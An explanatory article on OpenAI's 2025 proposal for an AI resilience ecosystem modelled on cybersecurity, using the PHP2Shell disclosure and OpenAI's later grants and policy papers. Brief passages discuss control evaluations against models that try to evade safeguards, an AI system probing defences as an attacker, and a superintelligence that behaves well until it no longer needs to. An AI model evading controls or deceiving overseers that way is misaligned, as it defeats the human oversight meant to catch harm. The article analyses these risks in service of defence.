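# OpenAI's 2025 proposal for an AI resilience ecosystem modeled on cybersecurity

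## What did OpenAI propose in November 2025?

On 6 November 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modeled on cybersecurity, the field that protects computers and networks from attack. AI resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm caused by artificial intelligence, and the ecosystem would be the many organizations, tools, standards and teams that together supply it. Resilience differs from making an AI system itself safe. For example, a company that trains its model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses is doing safety work, while a health agency that can detect and contain an outbreak provides resilience, whichever AI model was used to cause it.

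OpenAI proposed an AI resilience ecosystem in one paragraph of a short policy post, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and is now one of a handful of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Nine days before the post, it finished a long reorganization, under which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company and holds a large share of its equity. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, considered it unclear whether the foundation would use that power if profit and mission conflicted.

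OpenAI began by saying it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028 onward, but expected daily life to still feel "surprisingly constant". It described the risks of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, as "potentially catastrophic". It wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control and align them (make them pursue what their developers and users intend). It also raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down for further study as AI comes close to improving itself.

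Five recommendations followed, in this order:

1. Frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles, exchange safety research and news of fresh risks, and find ways to ease the pressure to race each other. OpenAI's example was a common standard for control evaluations, which test whether a lab's safeguards would hold against a model that tried to get around them.
2. Public oversight should grow in step with what AI can do.
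3. Society should build an AI resilience ecosystem.
4. Labs and governments should keep measuring and reporting AI's effects. OpenAI gave jobs as a case where prediction had gone badly.
5. Adults should be able to use AI on their own terms, within broad limits that society sets. OpenAI expects access to advanced AI to become a basic utility, like electricity or clean water.

OpenAI also compared its proposed agreement among labs to building codes and fire standards. The comparison is slightly odd, since building codes usually have the force of law and OpenAI was describing something competitors would agree among themselves.

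### Two schools of thought

Most of what OpenAI had to say about government comes under public oversight, where it described two schools of thought about AI.

In one scenario, AI is "normal technology". It spreads the way the printing press and the internet did, people have time to adapt, and the usual tools of public policy work. OpenAI placed the systems of late 2025 roughly here and concluded that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of existing technology should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". It said government should promote innovation, protect the privacy of conversations with AI, work with companies against misuse, and prevent a "50-state patchwork", the industry's phrase for each state writing its own AI law. State AI laws were already in dispute. Two weeks later, *AI #143*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, described what looked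 like an all-out White House push to block them without offering a substantive federal framework in their place.

In the other school of thought, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI reasoned that if society cannot adapt to this in the normal way, typical regulation will not do much either. Labs would probably have to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, including the government safety institutes that study advanced models. The main concerns would be bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI wanted accountability to public institutions to come first, but said the way to get there "might have to differ from the past".

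The disagreement is mostly about speed. That month, *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, quoted a joint statement by people on both sides. In it, even those who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* accepted that if strong general-purpose AI arrived and spread within ten years, things "would not be normal at all". The choice between the schools therefore depends on how soon one expects that to happen, and OpenAI did not say which forecast it believed.

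OpenAI sees little role for new legislation in either case. It argues that today's systems hardly need it and that superintelligence would develop too quickly for legislation to keep up. It therefore proposes relying on resilience instead.

### The resilience paragraph

OpenAI's four-sentence paragraph began by calling the ecosystem "essential" whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or superintelligence comes quickly. OpenAI didn't explain why, but one possible argument is that defenses can develop around a normal technology as they did around earlier inventions, while if superintelligence comes quickly, new rules will lag and society will depend on the defenses it already has. The fast scenario is a problem for the proposal because cybersecurity took decades to grow. If society can't adapt to AI at the normal pace, it may not be able to build an ecosystem at that pace either.

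OpenAI wrote that no "single policy or company" protected the early internet. Instead, it said, "we built an entire field of cybersecurity". Its examples were software, encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. Encryption protocols are shared methods of scrambling data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Emergency response teams are standing groups that coordinate the response to serious computer security incidents. OpenAI did not name an AI counterpart for any of these examples.

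OpenAI counted cybersecurity as a success because it "didn't eliminate risk, but it reduced it to a level society could live with", and people came to trust digital systems enough to build their lives and economies on them. Accepting some loss makes sense for card fraud or stolen passwords, where the damage is spread over many small losses and someone can compensate the victims. It makes less sense for the catastrophe OpenAI had warned of a few paragraphs earlier, which might happen only once. OpenAI did not say who decides what level of risk society can live with.

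Finally, OpenAI asked for "something analogous for AI" and saw "a powerful role for national governments" in promoting industrial policy to encourage it. Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries, through measures such as subsidies, tax breaks and public purchasing. Here OpenAI proposed that governments support the ecosystem, but did not propose that they regulate it or impose binding requirements.

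OpenAI described the resilience ecosystem in about a hundred words and did not claim to offer a design. It left open choices that a real program would have to make. It did not say whether AI needs a shared database of incidents, a team that labs must call when a model does damage, better detection of new pathogens, or all of these. It also did not name an organization to run any part of the ecosystem, estimate the cost, or say whether anything would be mandatory. The mention of industrial policy suggests that taxpayers would pay part of the cost, but OpenAI did not say what AI companies would pay. Under two of the other recommendations, frontier labs are to share safety research and report on AI's impacts, but the resilience paragraph does not mention them.

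### Where the comparison came from

OpenAI had already made the same comparison on 28 October, the day it announced its new structure. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the internet had required "a comprehensive cybersecurity ecosystem" to protect power grids, hospitals, banks, governments, companies and individuals, and that AI now needed "a parallel resilience layer". He named health and AI resilience as the two causes that the foundation's initial $25 billion commitment would fund. He wrote that AI resilience "is about maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", a definition broad enough to fit almost any AI policy.

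Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, explained the idea more clearly in a livestream that OpenAI (2025) broadcast the same day. He called AI resilience "a little bit broader" than AI safety and gave an example. As AI gets better at biology, someone might use it to start a pandemic. A safety measure would be to have models block questions about virology. But if OpenAI's models refuse, the attacker can use another company's, so society also needs a way to respond rapidly if a pathogen gets out. Zaremba said such an ecosystem should also address mental health and job losses.

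He then described how cybersecurity developed. In the internet's early days, people were afraid to type in a credit card number, and they phoned each other to say they should disconnect their computers when a virus spread. Now an industry protects governments, companies and ordinary users, and people keep their life savings online. He said "something analogous" would come for AI, and OpenAI used the same two words in the November post.

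Zaremba's pandemic example is a stronger argument for resilience than anything in OpenAI's post, and it doesn't depend on the cybersecurity comparison. A safeguard inside one company's model protects only against people who use that model. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer can't recall them.

Much of the November post had already appeared in the livestream. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave similar forecasts there of small discoveries in 2026 and larger ones by 2028. He also said that labs would need to share safety techniques and standards, and that the world might one day want to study the matter together before AI began improving itself. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, highlighted that passage and asked whether Altman would "walk the walk".

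OpenAI's leaders did not all mean the same thing by resilience. Altman's summary of the announcement used the term for everything that could help society through the transition to a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He included technical safety, economic impact, cybersecurity "and much more". This loses the useful part of Zaremba's version, the distinction between protecting society and making the AI safe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, stressed institutions. He hoped the foundation would "fill institutional gaps", since society probably needed new types of civic organization to take part in AI's development, he said in a conversation with OpenAI's online community that OpenAI (2025) posted on 31 October. By 2026, Zaremba had settled on "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", so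 that society can get the most from its benefits, as his definition in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

The expected sponsor also changed between October and November. Taylor, Zaremba and Kwon had all talked about what the foundation would do, but OpenAI's November post didn't mention the foundation and looked to national governments instead.

### How people received it

Mowshowitz published the first criticism before the November post, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He was responding to Taylor's October announcement and to Altman's summary of it, which he called "infinitely broad". He wrote that the money might pay for valuable technical safety research, or for ordinary charity that mostly hands out OpenAI's services. He did not object to defense in depth, but he did object to resilience as a strategy for superintelligence, writing that anyone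 whose plan is to make things resilient and trust that it will work out has "no plan". That criticism of the October announcement is fair, but it applies less to the November post, where OpenAI listed resilience alongside four other measures and separately insisted on alignment and control before anyone deploys superintelligence.

Journalists focused on the catastrophic risks. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) led with the danger to humanity and mentioned the resilience idea only briefly, in a list, as "an AI-resilient ecosystem". That phrase is misleading because it suggests an ecosystem that can itself survive AI, whereas OpenAI meant one that protects everyone else. The list also omitted individual empowerment. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* named the resilience ecosystem once, then merged OpenAI's two comparisons,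 describing safety principles, testing and international cooperation as "similar to building codes or cybersecurity standards". It also said that OpenAI called for independent audits, but the post does not.

Specialists said little about the paragraph. A week after the post, the newsletter Transformer published a long list of OpenAI news that included the release of GPT-5.1 and a copyright case won by German musicians, but not the recommendations. This is weak evidence, because it is only one issue of one newsletter and the post was no longer new by then. Still, no detailed response to the resilience paragraph from that month has been found.

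OpenAI's post ended with a call for industrial policy, which might have drawn attention because the company was then in a dispute over whether it wanted public money. On 5 November, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested a government guarantee for the financing of AI infrastructure. After a backlash, she said her point was about "building real industrial capacity", with government and the private sector each playing their part (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). On 6 November, the day of the post, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). The next day, US officials said they were not considering the idea (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

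No commentator appears to have connected Friar's remarks with the resilience paragraph at the time. Friar was talking about paying for data centers, while the paragraph is about defenses against harm from AI. But OpenAI never said which industries its industrial policy should support, and a company that sells AI for cyberdefense and biology could expect support.

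## Is cybersecurity a good model for managing AI risk?

Cybersecurity is a good model for AI harms that happen often and that people can recover from, such as fraud and hacking. The field learned most of what it knows from losses that society survived, so it is a poor model for the catastrophes OpenAI warned of in the same post.

### How cybersecurity developed

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. A design error made it infect the same machines over and over until they slowed to a crawl. It reached a commonly estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble telling anyone because many sites had disconnected from the network, which cut off their email.

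Within weeks, the US defense research agency DARPA paid for the first computer emergency response team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. A CERT takes reports of serious security incidents, investigates them, warns the people at risk and connects those who can help. It usually can't order anyone to do anything. Many countries and large companies now have one, and an international forum called FIRST has linked them since 1990.

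Competitors also had to learn to warn each other about cyberattacks. In 1998 the US government asked the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information-sharing centers, and financial firms opened theirs the next year. Competing banks use it to share details of attacks, often anonymously, so that other banks can prepare for them. OpenAI similarly recommends that frontier labs tell each other about new risks.

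Before 1999, security companies each used their own names for flaws, so two products could report one flaw as if it were two. That year, MITRE, an American nonprofit, started the CVE list, which gives every publicly known flaw a single identifier. A shared severity score from 0 to 10, called CVSS, followed in 2005. The basic score measures how much damage a flaw could do and how easily it could be exploited, but not how likely an attack is.

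Coordinated disclosure is the procedure for handling a flaw that the public doesn't know about yet. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and the two sides agree on a date to release the fix and the details together. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. Finders often set a deadline, because some companies used to leave reports unaddressed for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

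### PHP2Shell, from discovery to repair

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. AI helped researchers find the flaws, and the case involved nearly every institution described above.

The main flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory each request can use. If a request hit that limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who arranged this could corrupt the server's memory and take control. The second flaw was similar. After a fatal error, PHP could keep using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

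A developer first noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, had arranged the language's first outside security audit in years, and the developer was fixing one of the problems the auditors reported. Nobody could show a way to exploit the memory problem, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure".

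On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher privately reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz found another route of attack later in August. The foundation then made fixing the problem its top priority, but the fix still took another ten weeks.

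AI also gave the people who fix software flaws more reports to read. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team is a small mix of volunteers and paid developers, and that one of them has to read each report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

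The embargo held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online. A forum user had broken the embargo without knowing about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original, Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The foundation moved the release forward a day, to 21 October, but could not release the fix immediately because developers were still packaging it.

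Early that morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-to-run copies of open-source software, published versions containing the fix before everyone else, which let attackers study the fix to work out the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports were unconvincing. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported attempted attacks as early as 17 October. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, Chainguard protected its own customers while putting everyone still waiting for the official release at greater risk.

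Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about the flaws, then listed both as exploited on 26 October and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix them, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026).

It is harder to tell how many attacks succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Most of these were noise, and nobody had reported mass exploitation. The best public evidence of success came from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, whose decoy servers recorded attackers running 35 commands, though he warned that he had set up the decoys in a way that favored the attack. Palo Alto Networks, a large security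 company, withdrew its statement linking a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. Another company, Dream, said attackers had taken over 25 servers, some linked to the US government, but this was its own account and concerned a separate chain of attack.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked but that everyone had been lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, called the process a model in some ways but said it broke down "at the moment of truth". Both assessments are fair, because the flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, long enough for large web hosts to get the fix early, and then came out through carelessness. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether the industry had overreacted.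 That is hard to judge because patching and taking sites offline prevented some of the attacks that would have shown how serious the danger was.

The repair isn't finished either. The official patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get one. On 19 November the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

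### What would the AI counterparts be?

The table suggests the nearest AI counterpart for each of the five parts of cybersecurity that OpenAI named.

| Part of cybersecurity | Nearest counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Software, such as firewalls and virus scanners | Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model; tools that detect AI-assisted fraud | Software can't stop harm that happens outside computers, such as an outbreak |
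| Encryption protocols | None obvious | Nobody can give a comparable guarantee about how a model will behave |
| Standards | Shared tests for dangerous abilities; rules for how a company manages risk | It is harder to check whether a model meets them |
| Monitoring systems | Labs watching for misuse of their models; public health agencies watching for new pathogens | Labs can't see what people do with models on their own machines |
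| Emergency response teams | A team that labs, governments and victims contact when an AI system causes serious harm | There may be no patch for the team to distribute |

The biggest gap in the comparison is that AI safety has no equivalent of encryption. With a well-designed protocol, engineers can state exactly what an attacker would have to do to read a message and, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard, show that it would take an impractical amount of computing. That guarantee covers every message. A developer who tests a model on a million prompts learns how it responds to those prompts, but can only estimate how it will respond to others. Digital signatures help against impersonation by showing who made a video or a document, but they don't establish whether a model is safe.

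The comparison with cybersecurity is also weak for standards. A browser and a server must follow the same encryption standard to connect securely. AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) mostly describe how an organization should manage its AI, so a company could follow one carefully and still release a dangerous model.

A computer emergency response team (CERT) looks easier to copy, because most of its work is taking calls, checking facts and finding the right person to act, none of which requires a patch. For AI, that person might be a lab engineer who can restrict a model, or a health official, and someone would have to decide in advance whom the team should contact.

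### Objections to the comparison

**A model usually has no single faulty line to patch.** Its behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training. Developers can train it to refuse one dangerous request and find that a rewording still works, or that it now refuses harmless requests too. But real software is also messier than the objection suggests. The PHP developers had trouble with one memory problem for two years. A lab also has a large advantage over them if people use its model through its own servers, because it can add a filter or return to an earlier version for everyone at once, while the PHP developers relied on the owners of millions of servers to install an update.

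Reporting a flaw can be useful even when nobody knows how to fix it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) made that case and proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to general-purpose AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a shared center to pass reports on. The center matters because the same trick often works on models from several companies, so a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed. Coordinated disclosure is probably the part of cybersecurity that AI can copy most directly. Deciding when to publish is hard, though, because a flaw without a fix may never have a safe date like the patch release that ended the PHP2Shell embargo.

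**Developers can't recall an open-weight model.** Once people have downloaded it, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it. Some old copies of PHP will never get a patch either, but someone who runs an outdated web server is usually a potential victim and so has a reason to update. Someone who wants a model for an attack will keep the dangerous version and can often remove its safeguards by further training.

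The best reply is that cybersecurity has never been able to recall attackers' tools either, and instead protects the targets. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the recipient's email system is a better place for a defense. This works when the target is a computer, but when the target is the human body, the equivalent of a software patch may be a vaccine, which takes far longer to make and distribute.

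**The AI system may itself be the attacker.** A flaw in PHP does nothing until someone exploits it, while an AI system with goals of its own could look for gaps in the defenses and try again when one attempt fails. Cybersecurity still offers relevant experience. The Morris worm spread without anyone directing it and did more damage than its author intended. Companies can also apply to AI agents the measures that security teams already use against dishonest employees, such as giving each account only the access it needs, keeping records and requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions.

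These controls work only if the people reading the records understand them and can act in time. That is a reasonable hope for many current systems but a bad assumption for superintelligence, where Mowshowitz's complaint that resilience amounts to "no plan" is hard to answer.

**Cybersecurity took decades to mature.** The CVE list came eleven years after the first emergency response team, and the shared severity score came six years after that. There may be less time to prepare for AI risks. One reply is that this work can start with existing institutions, and another is that AI can speed up the defenders' work. PHP2Shell only partly supports the second. Researchers using AI needed 12 days to show how dangerous a neglected problem was, but agreeing on a fix, testing it and getting it to server owners took much longer, and AI did little to shorten the last step. Money would help with some of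 this. Whittaker noted that bug reports to the PHP Foundation were rising while its number of contributors stayed about the same, and that big technology companies weren't paying for their share of use.

The most serious objection is that cybersecurity learned from losses society could bear, while society may not recover from an AI catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one over ten years is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If a resilience program halves the yearly chance to 0.5%, the ten-year chance falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves roughly a one in twenty chance of catastrophe.

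Now suppose that AI fraud costs a country $1 billion a year, spread over many thousands of victims. A program that halves those losses would save $5 billion over ten years, and investigators could learn something from each remaining fraud about how to stop the next one. They could also see whether the program works by checking whether losses fall. It would be much harder to tell whether a program to prevent the catastrophe works, because in this example a decade without disaster has a 95% chance with the program and a 90% chance without it. Such a decade would therefore be very weak evidence that the program had done anything.

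The best reply is that people can learn from near misses. Aviation investigators study planes that almost collided, and health agencies can practice on natural outbreaks before anyone engineers one. PHP2Shell was arguably a near miss too, and the PHP security team is changing its rules so that a majority can decide when consensus fails. How well this works for AI depends on whether smaller failures of the same kind would come before a catastrophe. They might come before an engineered pandemic, since natural diseases test many of the same defenses. There is less reason to expect them from a superintelligent system that behaves well until it no longer needs to.

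### The case for resilience without cybersecurity

Resilience can still be worth building even if cybersecurity is a poor model for the worst risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argued for something very similar eighteen months before OpenAI's post. It argued that controlling who develops and uses a dangerous ability gets harder as more developers become able to build it, so society should also work on reducing the harm the ability does once it has spread.

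They divided such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterward. For AI-assisted election manipulation, a law might deter it, better detection might limit its effect, and a procedure for rerunning a compromised vote might remedy the damage. They defined resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting by assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. This framework is more useful than OpenAI's list of cybersecurity institutions because it starts from a particular harm and helps identify where someone could interrupt it.

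Bernardi and colleagues meant adaptation to complement controls on AI itself, which they suggested using partly to buy time for adaptation. Their examples included loss of control to AI decision-makers. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and make resilience the center of their policy. They argue that nobody can estimate AI's catastrophic risks well enough to justify drastic restrictions, and that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. But they also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would leave time for defenses to develop. OpenAI called resilience essential in the fast scenario too, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports that claim much less.

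## What has OpenAI done with the idea since, and what do critics say?

In the year after the November post, the OpenAI Foundation started a grant program called AI Resilience, and OpenAI published two sets of policy proposals. The grant program has substantial funding, but the public knows little about who receives it. The proposals became much more specific about audits and incident reports, but the ideas closest to the original paragraph have not yet been studied.

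### The foundation's money

The foundation hasn't said how it will divide its $25 billion commitment between health and AI resilience. It also gave no time frame, according to WDBO's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story from March 2026. That month, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programs, which also cover jobs and community groups. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend, even if nothing went to the other programs.

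Still, $1 billion is far more than the foundation gave away in 2024 ($7.6 million) or 2025 (about $41 million). The 2025 figure comes from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation ended 2025 with more assets than any other American charity. Nearly all of them are OpenAI shares or rights to shares, so its ability to pay for defenses against AI depends on how well OpenAI does.

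The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The foundation seems to have met its March target early, at least in commitments. The article gave no separate figure for resilience.

### What the resilience program covers

Taylor's March update named Zaremba as head of AI Resilience and listed three areas of work, which were young people, biosecurity and model safety. It did not include cybersecurity, the field OpenAI had proposed as the example to follow. In June, Zaremba added cybersecurity as a fourth area and said the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants.

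In biosecurity, Zaremba wants defenses that work against any pathogen, since someone might use AI to create a new one. His examples include early detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. In cybersecurity, he plans to help organizations that can't afford to upgrade their defenses quickly, because large companies can pay for their own. The money for young people will go first to independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

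Model safety covers independent testing, ways to verify that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research. It is an odd fit because Zaremba explained resilience in October 2025 by contrasting it with safety measures inside a model, and his program now pays for both. Grants for air filters and alignment research would both count toward the $130 million, so the total doesn't show how much is going to society's defenses.

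Zaremba also replaced the cybersecurity comparison with the histories of fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Workers and bystanders were electrocuted, and some cities debated giving up electricity. People then introduced insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories and the National Electrical Code. He argues that both technologies became safe because people built layers of protection around them.

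This history improves on the November paragraph in one respect, because it includes independent testers and codes. But Zaremba doesn't say which AI standards should be binding, as building codes usually are. His examples also share the weakness of the cybersecurity comparison, since cities learned from fires that other cities survived. He concedes that resilience took millennia to build for fire and decades for electricity, and that there are only years to build it for AI. He treats the short time as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt that the same method will work.

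### One grant in detail

Zaremba promised to name the recipients soon. The only grant whose recipient and amount are both public is $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which announced it later that summer in *Building a three day early warning*. There is no known public list of the other recipients. If the SecureBio grant is part of the $130 million, it makes up about 13% of that total.

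SecureBio looks for outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Because this method doesn't rely on a fixed list of germs, it could detect an engineered virus nobody has seen before. It now takes fourteen days to get from a sample to a result officials could act on. The grant is meant to cut that to three days within a year, mostly through faster transport, automated lab work and better use of computers. It also pays for swab collection in three more cities and for attempts to fool the system.

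The eleven days matter because an outbreak that doubled every three days, for example, would grow almost thirteenfold in that time. But an alarm doesn't stop an outbreak unless someone responds to it. This grant pays for a demonstration, and SecureBio says a system able to protect a whole country would need far more money.

The grant also creates a potential conflict of interest, because another part of SecureBio evaluates the biological risks of AI models, including OpenAI's. SecureBio says that its evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets, that the grant can fund only detection, and that the grant doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish. These protections are sensible, but they can't entirely remove the incentive to please the foundation, since SecureBio will presumably want more money from it when the year is over.

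The foundation has published more about its health grants. By September it had announced at least $225 million: $100 million in an Alzheimer's program and more than $125 million for work described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), which gives examples of intended recipients. Model safety seems to be further behind. In a summer job notice, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the foundation was still looking for a "founding grantmaker" to run the program's grants and help write its strategy.

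OpenAI the company also spends money on resilience, separately from the foundation's grants. A week after the November post, it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a startup working on defenses against AI-enabled bioweapons. It had backed another biosecurity company, Valthos, a month earlier, as The Star reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). In November 2026 it pledged $2 million in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Its largest commitment is $1 billion for cyberdefense, which The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Unlike the foundation's grants, the startup investments could make money for OpenAI. This gives OpenAI a financial interest in which defenses governments buy, though it doesn't make the defenses bad.

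### The April 2026 proposals

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper with twenty policy ideas that it called "intentionally early and exploratory" on the paper's web page. Eleven concern the economy, such as a public wealth fund and benefits that follow workers between jobs. OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists the other nine under "building a resilient society". Four of these nine begin to add details missing from the November paragraph.

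The first is an "AI trust stack", a set of systems for checking where AI output came from, what an AI system did and who is accountable for it, while protecting people's privacy. For example, a bank might use one to check that an AI agent moving money has the customer's permission.

OpenAI also proposed audits before and after release for the few models capable enough to threaten national security. It wanted standards for these audits and a network of auditors.

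Model-containment playbooks are plans, agreed in advance, for limiting harm from a dangerous AI system that is already loose or cannot be recalled. If thieves stole a model from a lab, a useful playbook would specify who warns the cloud companies that might be running copies and who has the authority to make them stop.

Finally, an incident reporting system would have companies tell the authorities about AI failures, misuse and near misses.

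Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, called the paper "a real improvement" on earlier ones and praised its ideas on auditing and incident reporting (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*). Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that the ideas weren't wrong but most weren't new, and that the hard part was building mechanisms to carry them out.

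Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, was harsher. He wrote that changes this large won't happen without heavy political work, so he read the paper as public relations that provides "cover for regulatory nihilism". On this view, a company can avoid modest rules today by talking about sweeping reforms that nobody is about to pass. Leicht proposed that the AI industry instead put its lobbying money behind the agenda.

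OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that was campaigning against Alex Bores. Bores was the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Calvin told Goldman he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

Eryk Salvaggio, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint about California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols for the most capable models, and would have created a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the bill with the April paper and found many of the same proposals. He also offered a sympathetic reading, that OpenAI objected to a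 state regulating frontier AI, or to the bill's details, and not to its goals. That is possible, but OpenAI asked for a veto, when a company that shared the bill's goals could have proposed amendments.

Salvaggio also accused OpenAI of wanting the public to pay for safety work it used to do itself, which he called "nationalizing the alignment team". By his account, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, delivered 1–2%, and then dissolved the team. This is a serious criticism of how OpenAI treated its own researchers, but a weaker argument against public evaluation, because a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own models, however much it spends on testing them. Governments can pay for independent testing and still expect the lab to pay for alignment.

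OpenAI offered to fund further work on the ideas with research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible recipients.

### The June 2026 federal blueprint

Two months later, OpenAI turned part of the list into a proposal for Congress, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It has three parts: a national law based on those of California, New York and Illinois; a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models; and a government-wide resilience strategy.

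| Idea | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | For the few models that threaten national security, before and after release | Yearly outside audits of large developers, plus a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released |
| Incident reporting | Companies report failures, misuse and near misses | A legal duty to report critical safety incidents involving deployed models |
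| AI trust stack | Build systems to verify AI output and actions | Agencies study whether it is feasible |
| Model-containment playbooks | Develop coordinated response plans | Agencies study whether they are feasible |

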